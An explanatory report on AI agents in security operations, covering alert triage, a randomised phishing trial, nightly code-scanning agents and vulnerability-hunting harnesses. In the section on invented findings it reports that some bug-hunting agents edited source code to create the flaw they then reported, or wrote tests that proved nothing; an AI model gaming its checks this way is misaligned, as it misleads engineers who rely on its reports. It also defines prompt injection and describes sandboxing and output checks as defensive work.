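# AI agents in security operations: benefits, risks and accountability

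## What is a security operations agent, and what does a daily scan involve?

A security operations agent is a language model with tools, data and a goal that does security work in several steps it chooses itself. Organisations use these agents for the routine work of defending their computers, which includes sorting alerts, scanning code overnight, drafting fixes, and writing small programs for these tasks. Human teams and older software did this work before, and most of the vocabulary used to describe it comes from them.

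### Who watches, and what they watch

The chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive in charge of an organisation's information security. A CISO sets priorities, argues for budget and staff, and answers to the rest of management for the risks that remain. The security operations centre (SOC) is the team that does the daily monitoring, looking for attacks on the organisation's systems and responding to them. Many organisations outsource part of this monitoring. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) surveyed 444 practitioners for the SANS Institute, a training organisation. It lists round-the-clock monitoring among the functions that SOCs most often outsource, typically to cover nights or to do the initial review of alerts.

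A SOC works from logs, in which computers, network devices and online services record each login, program start and outside connection. A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects these logs in one place where analysts can search them. Detection rules run over the logs, and a match raises an alert. Someone then decides whether to close the alert or pass it on for investigation, which is called alert triage. Passing an alert to a human or a more senior analyst is called escalation. Nearly all the SOCs in Crowley's survey do triage, and experience with a SIEM is the skill they look for most when they hire.

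Most alerts turn out to be harmless, partly because attackers and administrators do many of the same things. The alerts that Microsoft says its triage agent can handle include a new account in a machine's administrator group, a network scanning tool, and a remote-login server running where one is unusual. An intruder or a technician fixing something might cause any of these.

The other reason is that harmless events far outnumber attack events. Suppose a company logs a million events a day, ten of which belong to an attack, and its rules catch nine of the ten but misfire on one harmless event in a thousand. The SOC then receives nine real alerts and about 1,000 false positives (alerts raised by harmless activity), so under 1% of its alerts come from real attacks. The tenth attack event, which raised no alert, is a false negative. A base rate is the proportion of the cases being judged that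 are of the kind sought. For the rules, which judge events, it is ten in a million. For the person or agent who triages the alerts, it is the share of alerts that come from real attacks, here nine in about 1,009. This share is also the precision of the rules.

*AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that enterprises face upwards of 3,000 alerts a day, that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace, and that many organisations leave nearly half of all alerts uninvestigated. This backlog is the usual argument for agents, whatever the measured savings turn out to be.

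### How an agent differs from a scanner and a playbook

Security operations centers (SOCs) automated much of their work long before language models. A scanner compares files or network addresses with a list of known bad patterns and reports every match. A playbook is a script for handling one kind of case. For example, when an employee reports a phishing email, a playbook can look up the sender, check the links against a blocklist, and delete the message if any link matches. The playbook's author fixes the steps and branches in advance, so a case the author did not foresee either goes to a person or is not handled.

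An agent is given a goal instead of a script. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, a review of 100 peer-reviewed papers, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain that a bare language model takes one prompt and returns one response, whereas an agent works in a loop. It observes the current state, selects an action, executes it, and reasons over the result to choose the next one. To act, the model writes the name of a tool and its inputs. An ordinary program around the model then runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit on steps or cost.

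For example, an agent might receive an alert about a login from a foreign country at three in the morning and have to decide whether it is an attack. It might first search the SIEM for the employee's logins over the past month and find none from that country. It might then check the device and find that it is the employee's usual laptop, which suggests a business trip. Finally, it might search for changes to the mailbox since the login, find a new rule that forwards every invoice to an outside address, and escalate the alert. A playbook could have run the same three queries, but only if its author had thought of checking the mailbox beforehand.

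*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast for monitoring in general. Classical monitoring tests predefined data against fixed thresholds. An agent can keep context from one event to the next, widen the search to related users and machines, and fetch more logs when the first ones look suspicious. According to the survey, this also makes the agent's behaviour harder to predict and audit. Two runs on the same alert may take different paths.

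The word "agent" is used loosely. Nie and colleagues found that some papers use it for a single model with tools and others for whole teams of models with planners, executors and critics. "CISO agent" is an even looser term. It refers to a bundle of tasks, such as a nightly scan, a triage queue and a weekly summary for management, which one agent or several may perform. What legal weight the title CISO carries is a separate question.

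### Four terms about access

A service account is a login that belongs to a program rather than a person. Microsoft's triage agent, for instance, runs under an identity created for it or a user account that an administrator sets aside.

Least privilege is the rule that an account gets only the access its task needs. An agent that sorts phishing reports has to read the reported emails but does not need to change the company's firewall.

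An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do if it made a mistake or an attacker took it over. It grows with every permission the agent has and every password it can access.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places text in the material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The text can be in a web page, an email or a log line, since all of these reach the model in the same form as its legitimate instructions.

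### One night's run

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned service where developers store and share code, runs a scheduled agent of this kind on one of its own projects and has described one of the agent's runs. The project, GitHub Agentic Workflows, is a system for running agents on a repository, which holds a project's code and its history. According to GitHub's *gh-aw*, the owner of a workflow writes one file in two parts. The header sets what triggers the agent, which permissions and tools it has, and which model it uses. Below the header, the owner describes the agent's task in ordinary prose. A compiler then turns the file into a job for GitHub's existing automation service.

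The Daily Security Red Team Agent uses Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic. A red team attacks its own organisation to find weaknesses, but this agent only reads code. It runs automatically on a schedule. According to GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026), run 123 began at 23:47 UTC on Sunday 31 May 2026 and took about six minutes.

The agent's territory is two folders of setup scripts. These scripts run early in the automated process that builds and tests software, often with elevated permissions and before most other controls are in place, so a tampered script would affect everything after it. The agent looks for four things:

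- backdoors;
- leaks of passwords and other secrets;
- destructive operations;
- signs of a supply-chain attack, which is an attack that reaches its victims through software they trust and install.

That night, the agent downloaded the project's full history of 12,465 changes and scanned 717 files, 379 of them in what GitHub calls production scope. It repeated its loop 16 times. Fourteen of its tool calls were command-line operations, and it used twelve of these to go through the folders and two to read notes saved by earlier runs. The run used a little over a million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text.

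The agent found twelve suspicious passages and dismissed all of them, giving reasons. Commands that can execute arbitrary text turned out to be version-control and text-matching operations. Encoded strings, a common hiding place for malicious code, held content from GitHub's own interface. The delete commands only affected the job's workspace or cleaned up credentials, and an unexplained network address belonged to a documented internal gateway. A pattern scanner could have flagged the same twelve passages, but an engineer would have had to work out each explanation.

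A thirteenth item did not fully pass because one installer skips the integrity check on a downloaded file if the server responds that the checksum (the fingerprint used for comparison) does not exist. The agent filed no new report because its saved notes already listed this as a low-severity weakness.

The agent can change very little. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) sets out the threat model: the engineers assume that an agent will try to read and write things it should not, and they keep passwords and access tokens out of its container. By default it can read the repository but not write to it. To report a problem, it files a request. One job checks the agent's output for injected instructions, leaked secrets and malicious code, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*. A separate job with its own permissions then creates the issue, a ticket in the project's public or internal list of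 things to fix, as GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes. The red team agent may open at most five issues in a run. On 31 May it opened none and only logged its findings. Without that log entry, nobody could tell a night with no findings from a night when the scan broke down.

GitHub called the result "clean", although the installer's known weakness was still there in the morning. The result means only that the model checked two folders and flagged nothing new in them as deserving a ticket. The rest of the repository was outside the agent's scope. The agent made twelve passes over 717 files in six minutes, which suggests that it searched for telltale patterns and then looked more closely at the matches. If so, it would have missed a backdoor that resembled none of the patterns. In its account, GitHub does not mention any human review of the twelve dismissals or any test with planted flaws.

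Since 12 May GitHub has been comparing the false-positive rates of two ways of running the scan, a single pass and repeated rounds. The comparison cannot measure how often either one misses a real backdoor, because that would require knowing where the backdoors are. The account also comes from the company that makes the product, and GitHub credits instalments of the same series from September 2026 to Copilot, its own AI assistant. The counts of files and tool calls are probably sound, but the praise for the agent's reasoning deserves less weight.

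### Four degrees of delegation

How much an organisation delegates to the agent depends on what happens after the agent reaches a conclusion. The login from abroad is again the example.

| Degree | What the agent does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises | Gathers the related log entries and describes them | Judges the case and acts |
| Recommends | Adds a verdict and proposes locking the account | Decides, and locks the account by hand |
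| Acts after approval | Prepares the lock and waits | Approves or refuses |
| Acts alone under supervision | Locks the account and records why | Watches, and can unlock it |

In the third degree, a human in the loop must approve an action before it happens. In the fourth, the agent acts without prior approval, while a human on the loop watches and can stop or reverse the action.

An agent can have different degrees of autonomy for different actions. Microsoft's triage agent starts automatically when a relevant alert appears. If it classifies the alert as a false positive, it closes it without waiting for an analyst and gives a written explanation. If it classifies the alert as malicious, it only makes a recommendation and leaves the incident open for an analyst to investigate. This is a cautious way to avoid disruption, but a wrongly closed alert is also the error people are least likely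 to notice, because the case has left the queue. GitHub's agent can have tickets opened without anyone's approval, but it leaves the code itself to others.

Organisations seem to move down the table over time. *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, a Help Net Security opinion piece that promotes the security vendor Exaforce, describes teams that start with an assistant whose recommendations an analyst approves. They later let it act within set limits on the kinds of alert where it has a good record. Exaforce has a commercial interest in teams taking that last step, but the order seems plausible.

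### How common this is in late 2026

Products for the fourth degree are on the market. Microsoft offers its agent as a finished product for emails that employees report as phishing, and as a preview for some cloud and identity alerts.

Use is harder to establish because the surveys ask different questions. Crowley's survey, which has commercial sponsors but comes from a training body, found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined SOC workflow. The others mostly use AI individually, without agreed rules or consistent checks on its output. Neither figure is a count of agents, and the 79% would include an analyst who asks a chatbot to explain a log entry.

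A survey of 650 CISOs for Splunk, a SIEM maker owned by Cisco, produced a much lower number. Only 6% had deployed agentic AI in security operations (Turner, 2026). That figure is probably too low by now, because the fieldwork for what appears to be the same survey dates from July and August 2025 (IT Brief New Zealand), and figures in this field go out of date quickly. For example, SANS Institute (2026) found that the share of practitioners who use AI in red-team work rose from 33% to 61% within a year.

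Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) provides the only breakdown by degree of autonomy. Of the security professionals surveyed, 14% let AI take some remediation actions in their SOC independently, 70% let it act with human approval, 13% let it only recommend actions, and 2% give it no part in decisions. Among executives, 18% believe that AI acts independently in their own organisations. Darktrace sells AI security products and concedes that some respondents may confuse one type of AI with another, so the 14% may well include older automation that involves no language model. If the figures are even roughly right, AI in most respondents' SOCs needed human approval before it acted.

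## How much monitoring work can an agent take over?

An agent can take over most of the reading in at least one SOC job, sorting the emails that employees report as phishing. A randomised trial supports this. The evidence for broader monitoring comes mainly from companies describing their own systems, plus one field study by university researchers. Nearly all of these sources measure the time an agent saves more carefully than the attacks it misses.

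### A trial with 167 analysts

Large enterprises can receive hundreds or thousands of phishing reports a week, most of them about harmless mail. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested Microsoft's triage agent on such reports before its general release, when the agent handled only reported emails. Bono works for Microsoft, but the 167 security analysts in the trial came from outside the company.

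The material was a random sample of 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders found 11 malicious and 82 harmless. Each analyst received a queue of 25 emails and marked each one malicious or not, working from screenshots, the message text, its links and its attachments. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- The Control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
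- The Aware group (56) saw the emails the agent had flagged as malicious first, and saw its verdict and a short explanation for every email. Bono told them that about 80% of its malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless ones were correct.
- The Blind group (59) had the same order as the Aware group but did not know that an AI had set it, and saw no verdicts.

The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails, so Bono planted some. To create a false negative, Bono changed the agent's verdict on a malicious email to harmless and attached an explanation the agent had written for a similar harmless email. To create a false positive, Bono did the reverse. Each queue held one false negative, one false positive, and four malicious and 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts.

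Five of the 25 emails were therefore malicious, and the agent appeared to have caught four of them, a recall of 80%. Its precision was also 80%, since four of its five flags were correct. According to Bono, these values are close to what Microsoft measures internally on large random samples.

### The resolve-benign rule

Under what Bono calls the resolve-benign protocol, the agent closes the emails it judges harmless and analysts see only the rest. No group in the trial worked this way, because the Aware analysts read all 25 emails. Bono calculated the effect afterwards by combining the analysts' answers on the flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the others.

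On this calculation, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of their time as the control group. Suppose employees report 100 emails, 12 of them malicious. At the trial's average speeds, an analyst without the agent needs almost four hours to read all 100 and finds nine or ten of the attacks. If a faultless agent first closes the 88 harmless emails, the analyst spends about 34 minutes on the remaining 12 and confirms ten or eleven. The gain comes mostly from saving the analyst more than three hours, since the analyst finds only about one more attack. These rounded averages put the gain somewhat above Bono's 6.5.

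When Microsoft announced the agent's general availability, it said the agent identified "6.5X more malicious alerts" but left out the qualifier "per analyst minute".

The gain shrinks when the agent makes mistakes, and when more of the mail is malicious and there is less to hide:

| Malicious share of mail | Agent's precision and recall | Attacks found per analyst minute, relative to control | Share of gain from closing mail unseen |
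|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100% | 6.5 times | 83% |
| 12% | 80% | 5.0 times | 78% |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times | 87% |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times | 83% |

The last column comes from the Blind group. Bono applied the resolve-benign rule to their answers too. They had seen no verdicts, so any gain they showed came from the shorter queue. The remaining 17% or so came from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

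When analysts read the whole queue, the verdicts saved little or no time. The Aware group took 50.5 minutes on average and the control group 56.9, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.471). The Aware analysts did spend their time differently. They gave malicious emails about 2.8 minutes each, against 1.9 in the control group, and seem to have spent less on harmless ones. (Bono's table labels the times per email as seconds, but they match the totals only as minutes.)

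Accuracy also improved on Bono's main measure, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The control group averaged 0.53. Under the resolve-benign rule, the score was 0.93 with a faultless agent and 0.77 with an agent that is right 80% of the time. Bono reports these as improvements of 77% and 48%.

Most of that improvement is in precision. More than half of the emails that control analysts called malicious were harmless. The payment scheme probably contributed, because analysts earned four points for catching a malicious email and only one for correctly clearing a harmless one. Analysts could therefore expect to score more by flagging any email with more than a one-in-five chance of being malicious. The agent's verdicts on the closed mail were not subject to that incentive, so the comparison makes the agent look somewhat better than it is.

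Recall matters more to a defender, and the result for recall is less favourable. Of every 100 malicious emails, an agent with 80% recall flags 80 and closes the other 20 without an analyst seeing them. The Aware analysts confirmed 88% of the malicious emails that the agent flagged, so together they catch about 70 of the 100, compared with the 79% that the control group caught without help.

Bono found no statistically significant difference between the two. After adjustment for the analysts' experience, the gap shrinks from nine percentage points to four (p = 0.497), and Bono concludes that the productivity gains do not reduce protection. That conclusion is too strong, because each analyst saw only five malicious emails and the trial could easily have missed a real loss of several points. In the research question, Bono gave three points either way as an example of an acceptable change in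 recall, and the four-point estimate is outside that range.

### When the agent wrongly clears an attack

Every Aware analyst saw one malicious email that the agent had apparently cleared. Of these analysts, 46% cleared it too, while 17% of the control group missed such an email. That is roughly 26 of 56 analysts compared with 9 of 52, a difference of 29 percentage points that is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). This is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

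The analysts did not defer in the same way to the agent's malicious verdicts. They accepted 54% of the planted false alarms, while the control group, which saw no verdict, wrongly called 48% of the same kind of email malicious. This difference could be due to chance. The analysts probably deferred less to these verdicts because they looked more closely at an email after a warning than after an all-clear.

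Bono uses this finding to defend the resolve-benign rule. If analysts mostly agree with the agent's all-clears, showing them those emails costs time and catches little. But the Aware analysts still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had cleared. Working through Bono's percentages for an agent with 80% recall gives the following comparison:

| Of every 100 malicious emails | Analysts without the agent | Resolve-benign rule | Analysts read everything and see the verdicts |
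|---|---|---|---|
| Caught among the 80 the agent flags | n/a | 70 | 70 |
| Caught among the 20 the agent clears | n/a | 0 | 11 |
| Caught in total | 79 | 70 | 81 |

On these figures, a second look at cleared emails catches 11 more of every 100 attacks. If 12% of reported mail is malicious, analysts would spend about two hours reading cleared emails for each extra attack they caught. Some SOCs would accept that and others would not, and a team could also check only a sample of the cleared emails. Each option trades time against protection, which Bono's phrase "no protection costs" obscures.

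### How far the trial can be trusted

Bono strengthened the study by assigning the analysts at random, using real emails, and separating the effect of a shorter queue from the effect of the verdicts. Bono also published the finding about wrongly cleared mail, even though it could reflect badly on the product.

The trial's main weakness is that its findings about malicious email come from only 11 messages, and a different 11 could have given different results. The two headline figures, 6.5 times and 77%, also depend on the agent making no mistakes. Microsoft's internal measurements are closer to the 80% scenario, so five times and 48% are better figures to quote for a SOC with a similar share of malicious mail.

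The planted errors are also easier to catch than real ones. Bono put them on emails that the agent had classified correctly, while the attacks an agent really misses are probably well disguised, and people miss those more often too. A real error would also come with an explanation written for that email, which might persuade more analysts than one borrowed from another email. Both points suggest that a second look by a human would catch fewer than 54% of real misses. The resolve-benign rule would then let through fewer additional attacks than the table implies, but the attacks the agent misses would be harder for anyone to find.

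The analysts were paid to use the agent for the first time, in a single session. Bono expects later versions to be more accurate and therefore calls the gains conservative. But a team that has seen an agent be right for six months may check its all-clears even less than these analysts did.

Bono's trial covered only phishing, but on its product page Microsoft cites the agent's results in "controlled evaluations" and also offers the agent for cloud and identity alerts. These include alerts for log tampering and for a possible reverse shell (a connection that lets an intruder control a machine remotely). If the agent wrongly dismisses one of these alerts, it could miss an attacker who is already inside the network.

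According to Microsoft, an analyst who disagrees with the agent's verdict can change it, explain why in plain language, and save the explanation as a lesson for similar emails. This feedback works only for email alerts so far, and it depends on someone opening a case that the agent has already closed.

### CLUE: an agent across a whole company's alerts

Phishing triage is a narrow task with a standard set of evidence. In May 2026 Anthropic described a broader system that its security team uses, called CLUE, for "Claude Looks Up Evidence". The team had a working prototype in a day and finished the design documents and implementation within a week. It wrote much of the software by instructing Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In the same account, Anthropic says the work took several months, so the week probably refers to a first version.

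CLUE Triage, one of CLUE's two parts, examines every incoming alert before a human analyst does. It looks for context in the company's chat messages, internal documents, code and data stores. It then labels the alert as a false positive, a true positive, malicious behaviour or expected behaviour, and adds a confidence score. For example, a configuration change that looks suspicious on its own may turn out to be maintenance that engineers discussed in chat the day before.

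CLUE Investigate answers questions that analysts ask in ordinary language, such as which logins to a system failed in the past day. A coordinating model splits the question among other models, which search the logs at the same time, and then combines their findings into a summary. An average session takes three to four minutes and involves 25 tool calls and nearly 11 database queries. In one demonstration, the team asked whether, in the past two months, three contractors had opened documents they should not have seen. Jackie Bow, who leads the team, estimates that this check would have taken at least half a day by hand.

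Bow's team limits which tools and data CLUE can use but does not prescribe the steps of an investigation. Bow says the model sometimes took steps her team would not have prescribed and found context they would have missed.

Anthropic reports that the share of alerts that turn out to be false positives fell from about one in three to 7%. It also reports that over 30 days CLUE ran about 12,000 queries and 27,000 tool calls, which it estimates would have taken people 1,870 hours. These are the company's own figures for a product built on the model it sells, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked them.

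The share of false positives could drop to 7% whether or not CLUE misses attacks. Suppose analysts used to receive 300 alerts, 100 of them false positives. If CLUE closes 85 of the false ones and nothing else, 15 of the remaining 215 are false, which is 7%. If it closes 89 false alerts and also wrongly closes 50 real ones, 11 of the remaining 161 are false, also 7%. The starting share is also unusually low for a SOC, perhaps because CLUE counts "expected behaviour" separately from false positives.

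The 1,870 hours should be treated with similar caution. At 25 tool calls a session, the total corresponds to roughly 1,100 sessions, each credited with about an hour and three-quarters of manual work. Those hours are saved only if someone would otherwise have done the work. Anthropic says its analysts had no time for lower-confidence alerts before CLUE, so part of the total is new work. Examining those alerts is a benefit, possibly a larger one than saving time, but it means the monthly saving is less than 1,870 hours.

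Anthropic says it has not yet measured how often CLUE misses something an analyst would have caught, or the reverse. Its team reviews CLUE's verdicts, records disagreements and keeps a transcript of every investigation. Benchmarks cannot replace that measurement because their miss rates vary too widely. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports 14 missed attacks out of 475, while *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports misses on between a third and a half of the alerts that showed an attack.

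### Savings when people still read every case

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of live use that does not come from a vendor. The researchers spent 14 months in the SOC of a large university, where two of them worked as analysts. They built an agent, the Companion, that reads a ticket, searches the SIEM and other sources, identifies the device and its owner, and drafts a report, but an analyst still decides every case. The agent runs on a model inside the university's network and cannot change anything in the systems it searches.

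Six experienced analysts used the Companion on 108 real tickets between late April and the end of July 2026. They kept at least part of its draft in their final report in 91% of cases, but agreed with its verdict in only 67% and kept its recommended action in 69%. In other words, they relied on the agent to collect evidence and often made the judgement themselves.

Most disagreements arose because the Companion was too cautious. It called 40 tickets uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from one rule about a tunnelling service. Intruders can use the service to hide their traffic, but students on a university network often run it for their own projects. The analysts knew this, but the Companion had no way to look it up. CLUE's access to chat messages and internal documents is meant to provide this kind of local knowledge.

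The Companion also made plain errors. On one ticket it reported malware on a computer because the alert text mentioned that malware as a reference. On another it invented a web address, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

The Companion judged 38 tickets harmless, and the analysts agreed every time. It may have been right in all 38 cases, but Bono's trial shows that analysts who see an all-clear tend to accept it. Banstola and colleagues did not have the tickets independently rechecked, and they acknowledge that the analysts cannot judge the agent's accuracy because its reasoning influenced them.

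The researchers estimate that the Companion's three heaviest users saved 30% to 50% of their time per ticket. One closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes, compared with an estimated 15 by hand, and another in 9.9 minutes, compared with 10 to 20. The third took 20.6 minutes, longer than that analyst's estimate for a routine ticket and about the same as for a complex one. The analysts estimated the manual times themselves and chose which tickets to give the Companion. But the recorded times include interruptions, so the savings may be larger than these times suggest.

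For the first four weeks, the analysts hardly used the Companion because they did not trust text that a model might have made up. The researchers then made its evidence easier to check by having it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Use then grew quickly, and in the last four weeks of the study the analysts used it for 48% of the SOC's tickets.

A saving of 30% to 50% is far smaller than the fivefold or greater gains that Bono and Anthropic report. The tasks and measures differ, but much of the gap probably exists because a person at the university still checks and closes each ticket, while the large gains in Bono's trial depend on people not reading most of the mail.

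The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a study conducted with the vendor Dropzone AI, found that analysts with the company's agent finished simulated investigations 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate. The study covered alerts that had already been escalated and needed a person to confirm them, so it did not measure how well the agent does the initial sorting of alerts.

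### Vendor figures and what customers report

Vendors also publish results from live use. Microsoft (2026) says that its phishing agent saves analysts at St. Luke's University Health Network, a hospital group, more than 200 hours a month. That is more than one full-time job, but the announcement does not explain how the time saved was measured.

Anthropic's *eSentire scales elite cybersecurity expertise with Claude in Amazon Bedrock* describes eSentire, a security company that monitors other organisations' systems. The company compared its agent with its most senior analysts on 1,000 real investigations and found 95% agreement. It also says the agent does in under seven minutes what used to take five hours. The agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the investigations concerned harmless activity. If that share was 95%, an agent that called everything harmless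 would reach 95% agreement and miss every attack.

Customers as a group are less enthusiastic. In an early 2026 survey of roughly 200 SOCs, about 10% said that AI had delivered excellent value, 19% said good value, and the other 71% said some value or none (The Hacker News, 2026). The question covered AI in general, including chat assistants and older tools as well as agents.

Many SOCs may also lack the measurements to judge an agent. Crowley found that the most commonly reported SOC metric, used by 70% of respondents, is the number of incidents handled, as it has been for ten years. An agent that closes more cases can raise that number whether or not it closes them correctly.

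## What do scheduled scans find, and can an agent build security tools?

Agents that scan code find many real flaws, including some that had gone unnoticed for 20 years. But many of the flaws they report as security vulnerabilities are ordinary bugs, and open-source maintainers receive reports much faster than they fix the flaws. Agents can also write scanning tools quickly, but much of the work comes later, in checking and maintaining them.

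### From a repository to a proposed fix

GitHub's red team agent only reads code, while larger systems also run it to test whether a suspected flaw is real. Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for millions of websites and applications, has published a detailed design for such a system. It took part in Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave about 50 partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and exploiting flaws for a general release.

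In Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company describes using the model on more than 50 of its own repositories. A single agent told to find vulnerabilities in a whole repository tended to wander. In 100,000 lines of code it usefully covered perhaps a tenth of a percent before it ran out of room for text. Cloudflare therefore built a harness, an ordinary program that splits the work among many agents and stores their results. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a later version that works with any model and covers 128 repositories. It works roughly as follows:

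1. Agents map the repository and note where outside data enters it. They turn the map into narrow tasks, such as checking one function for command injection, a flaw that lets an attacker's input run as a command.
2. A "hunter" agent takes one task, compiles the suspect code in an isolated environment and tries to break it. It must state who the attacker would be, and supply a test that demonstrates the flaw in the original code.
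3. An ordinary program checks that the files the hunter cites exist. A second agent, which cannot report findings of its own, then tries to disprove the claim.
4. If the flaw is in shared code, another agent looks at each program that uses this code and checks whether an outsider's input could reach the flaw.
5. Agents using a different model merge findings that a single fix would close. They also read the company's documentation, tickets and settings to judge whether the flaw is exposed in production, and rank it accordingly.
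6. An agent drafts a fix and runs the test again. The test should fail before the fix and pass after it. A person must review the change before it goes in.

The fourth step often determines whether a flaw matters. A mistake in a function that reads image files is serious if strangers can upload images, but much less so if the program only opens images the company made.

Agents can scan configuration in a similar way, by reading the files that set firewall rules, storage permissions and login policies, but the large published results are about code.

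### Cloudflare's results

By June 2026, Cloudflare's hunters had produced 20,799 candidate findings, of which about 12,057 survived the attempt to disprove them. Findings from another tool brought the total to 13,841. Agents then removed 5,442 duplicates and set aside 1,154 findings that concerned the wrong repository or posed little risk. That left 7,245 for engineers to act on.

These 7,245 findings had passed checks by programs and models. Cloudflare does not report how many its engineers accepted as real or how many they have fixed. Anthropic says Cloudflare's team considers the false-positive rate better than that of human testers, but gives no figure.

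Cloudflare does not claim a miss rate because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in its code. It reports that one run of its early version found only about half the bugs that several runs found together, and that repeat runs of the harness still find new ones. A single nightly scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the code is safe.

Cloudflare gives repair times for one illustrative run on a repository of about 30,000 lines. The run produced about 100 findings, which came down to 80 distinct bugs, and the system drafted fixes for all of them within 14 hours. Fixes for the ten or so most serious bugs reached production in 5 days, and the others over 15 to 20 days. These times are not an average over the 7,245.

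### What pattern scanners miss

Standard security tools include pattern scanners, which only match known mistakes, and fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to see if it crashes. An agent can also compare what the code does with what it is supposed to do.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the model found 271 security bugs, which Mozilla fixed in version 150 of its Firefox browser. The published examples include a 20-year-old bug and one in how Firefox handled tables on web pages. A cell can be set to span all the remaining rows of a table, and if there were more than 65,535 of them, the number no longer fitted in the space Firefox had reserved for it. Fuzzers had missed this for years, probably because random inputs rarely combine that setting with such a long table.

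Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that normal use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the bug. It does not mean that anyone has built a working attack, and an attacker would usually have to combine several such bugs to take over the browser.

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations. According to Stenberg (2026), AI tools detect when code does not match its comments, breaks the rules of the protocol it implements, or misuses another project's library. They can also check code for systems on which curl's developers cannot run their usual analysers. The tools find more instances of familiar mistakes, but Stenberg has not seen them report a new kind of vulnerability.

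### Invented and exaggerated findings

Cloudflare observed that models asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any. Some of its agents edited the source code so that their attack would work, then reported the bug they had created. Others wrote tests that proved nothing, such as one showing that a function for running commands does run commands. Cloudflare therefore requires a test against the original code. Mozilla's early trials with older models also produced too many false positives to be practical. This changed once it had better models and a harness that could run test cases.

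A working test shows that a bug exists, but people still have to judge whether it matters for security. The curl team checked two sets of reports from Anthropic's models. The first came from a scan with Mythos Preview in May 2026. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes the second, which came in November from an Anthropic service that scans open-source projects if they sign up.

| The curl team's verdict | May | November |
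|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 | 4 |
| Total reported as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |

All six confirmed vulnerabilities were low severity. One of the November reports had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described. The results probably look worse than they would for most software, because curl is one of the most thoroughly tested programs of its kind. The team had also recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability.

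Anthropic (2026) gives a much higher success rate for its scans of open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by 2 November and judged 94.2% valid, while curl confirmed 11% of its 45 reports. Anthropic's figure, unlike curl's, includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix because they pose no realistic threat. By a similarly loose standard, 41 of curl's 45 reports (91%) described a real problem.

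The models also overrate severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports on 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside firms, checked them and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating.

### Cerberus: three models and a judge

Cyberhaven, a data-security software company, uses agents to sort the output of ordinary scanners. Sirohi, Phillips and colleagues describe how the system, called Cerberus, works in *Inside a CISO's Playbook*.

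A scheduled job starts Cerberus every day. It collects findings from Cyberhaven's code and cloud scanners, removes duplicates, and copies the relevant source code and infrastructure files. Three agents, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then separately assess whether an attacker could reach each flaw in the company's systems.

Next, the agents see each other's evidence and can revise their verdicts. Suppose a scanner reports a library with a known flaw. One agent finds no use of the faulty function and rates the risk low, while another finds that a public web service calls the function. The first agent can now look at that call and correct its rating.

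Finally, Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, reads the debate and chooses one of four verdicts: fix now, fix soon, low, or information only. The verdict goes to a dashboard. Cerberus can also alert the security team and open a ticket with a suggested fix, which a developer reviews.

The debate can catch an oversight, but two agents that are wrong can also persuade the third to drop a correct verdict. Agreement after a debate is therefore weaker evidence than three matching verdicts from agents that never saw each other's work. The judge also comes from the same company as one of the debaters and may miss the same things. Cloudflare requires a working test, which is a stricter check, but Cyberhaven does not mention such a requirement.

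Cyberhaven says Cerberus reduced false positives by 85% compared with the raw scanner output, but gives no counts, dates or method. As with CLUE, a drop in false positives does not show how many real flaws the system dismissed. Because Cerberus starts from the scanners' findings, it cannot find flaws that they miss.

### A "CSO agent"

GenBrain AI sells agent.ceo, a platform for running a company with AI agents. It says it has one founder, 11 agents and no employees. One agent has the title of chief security officer (CSO). The company's accounts of this agent are also advertisements.

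*How Our AI Security Agent Found 34 Vulnerabilities in 11 Months* (Beeri, 2026) reports that the agent scans part of the company's 704 Python files every night. In 11 months it found one high-severity vulnerability, five medium and 28 low. Most of the low-severity ones were web addresses that returned data without checking who was asking.

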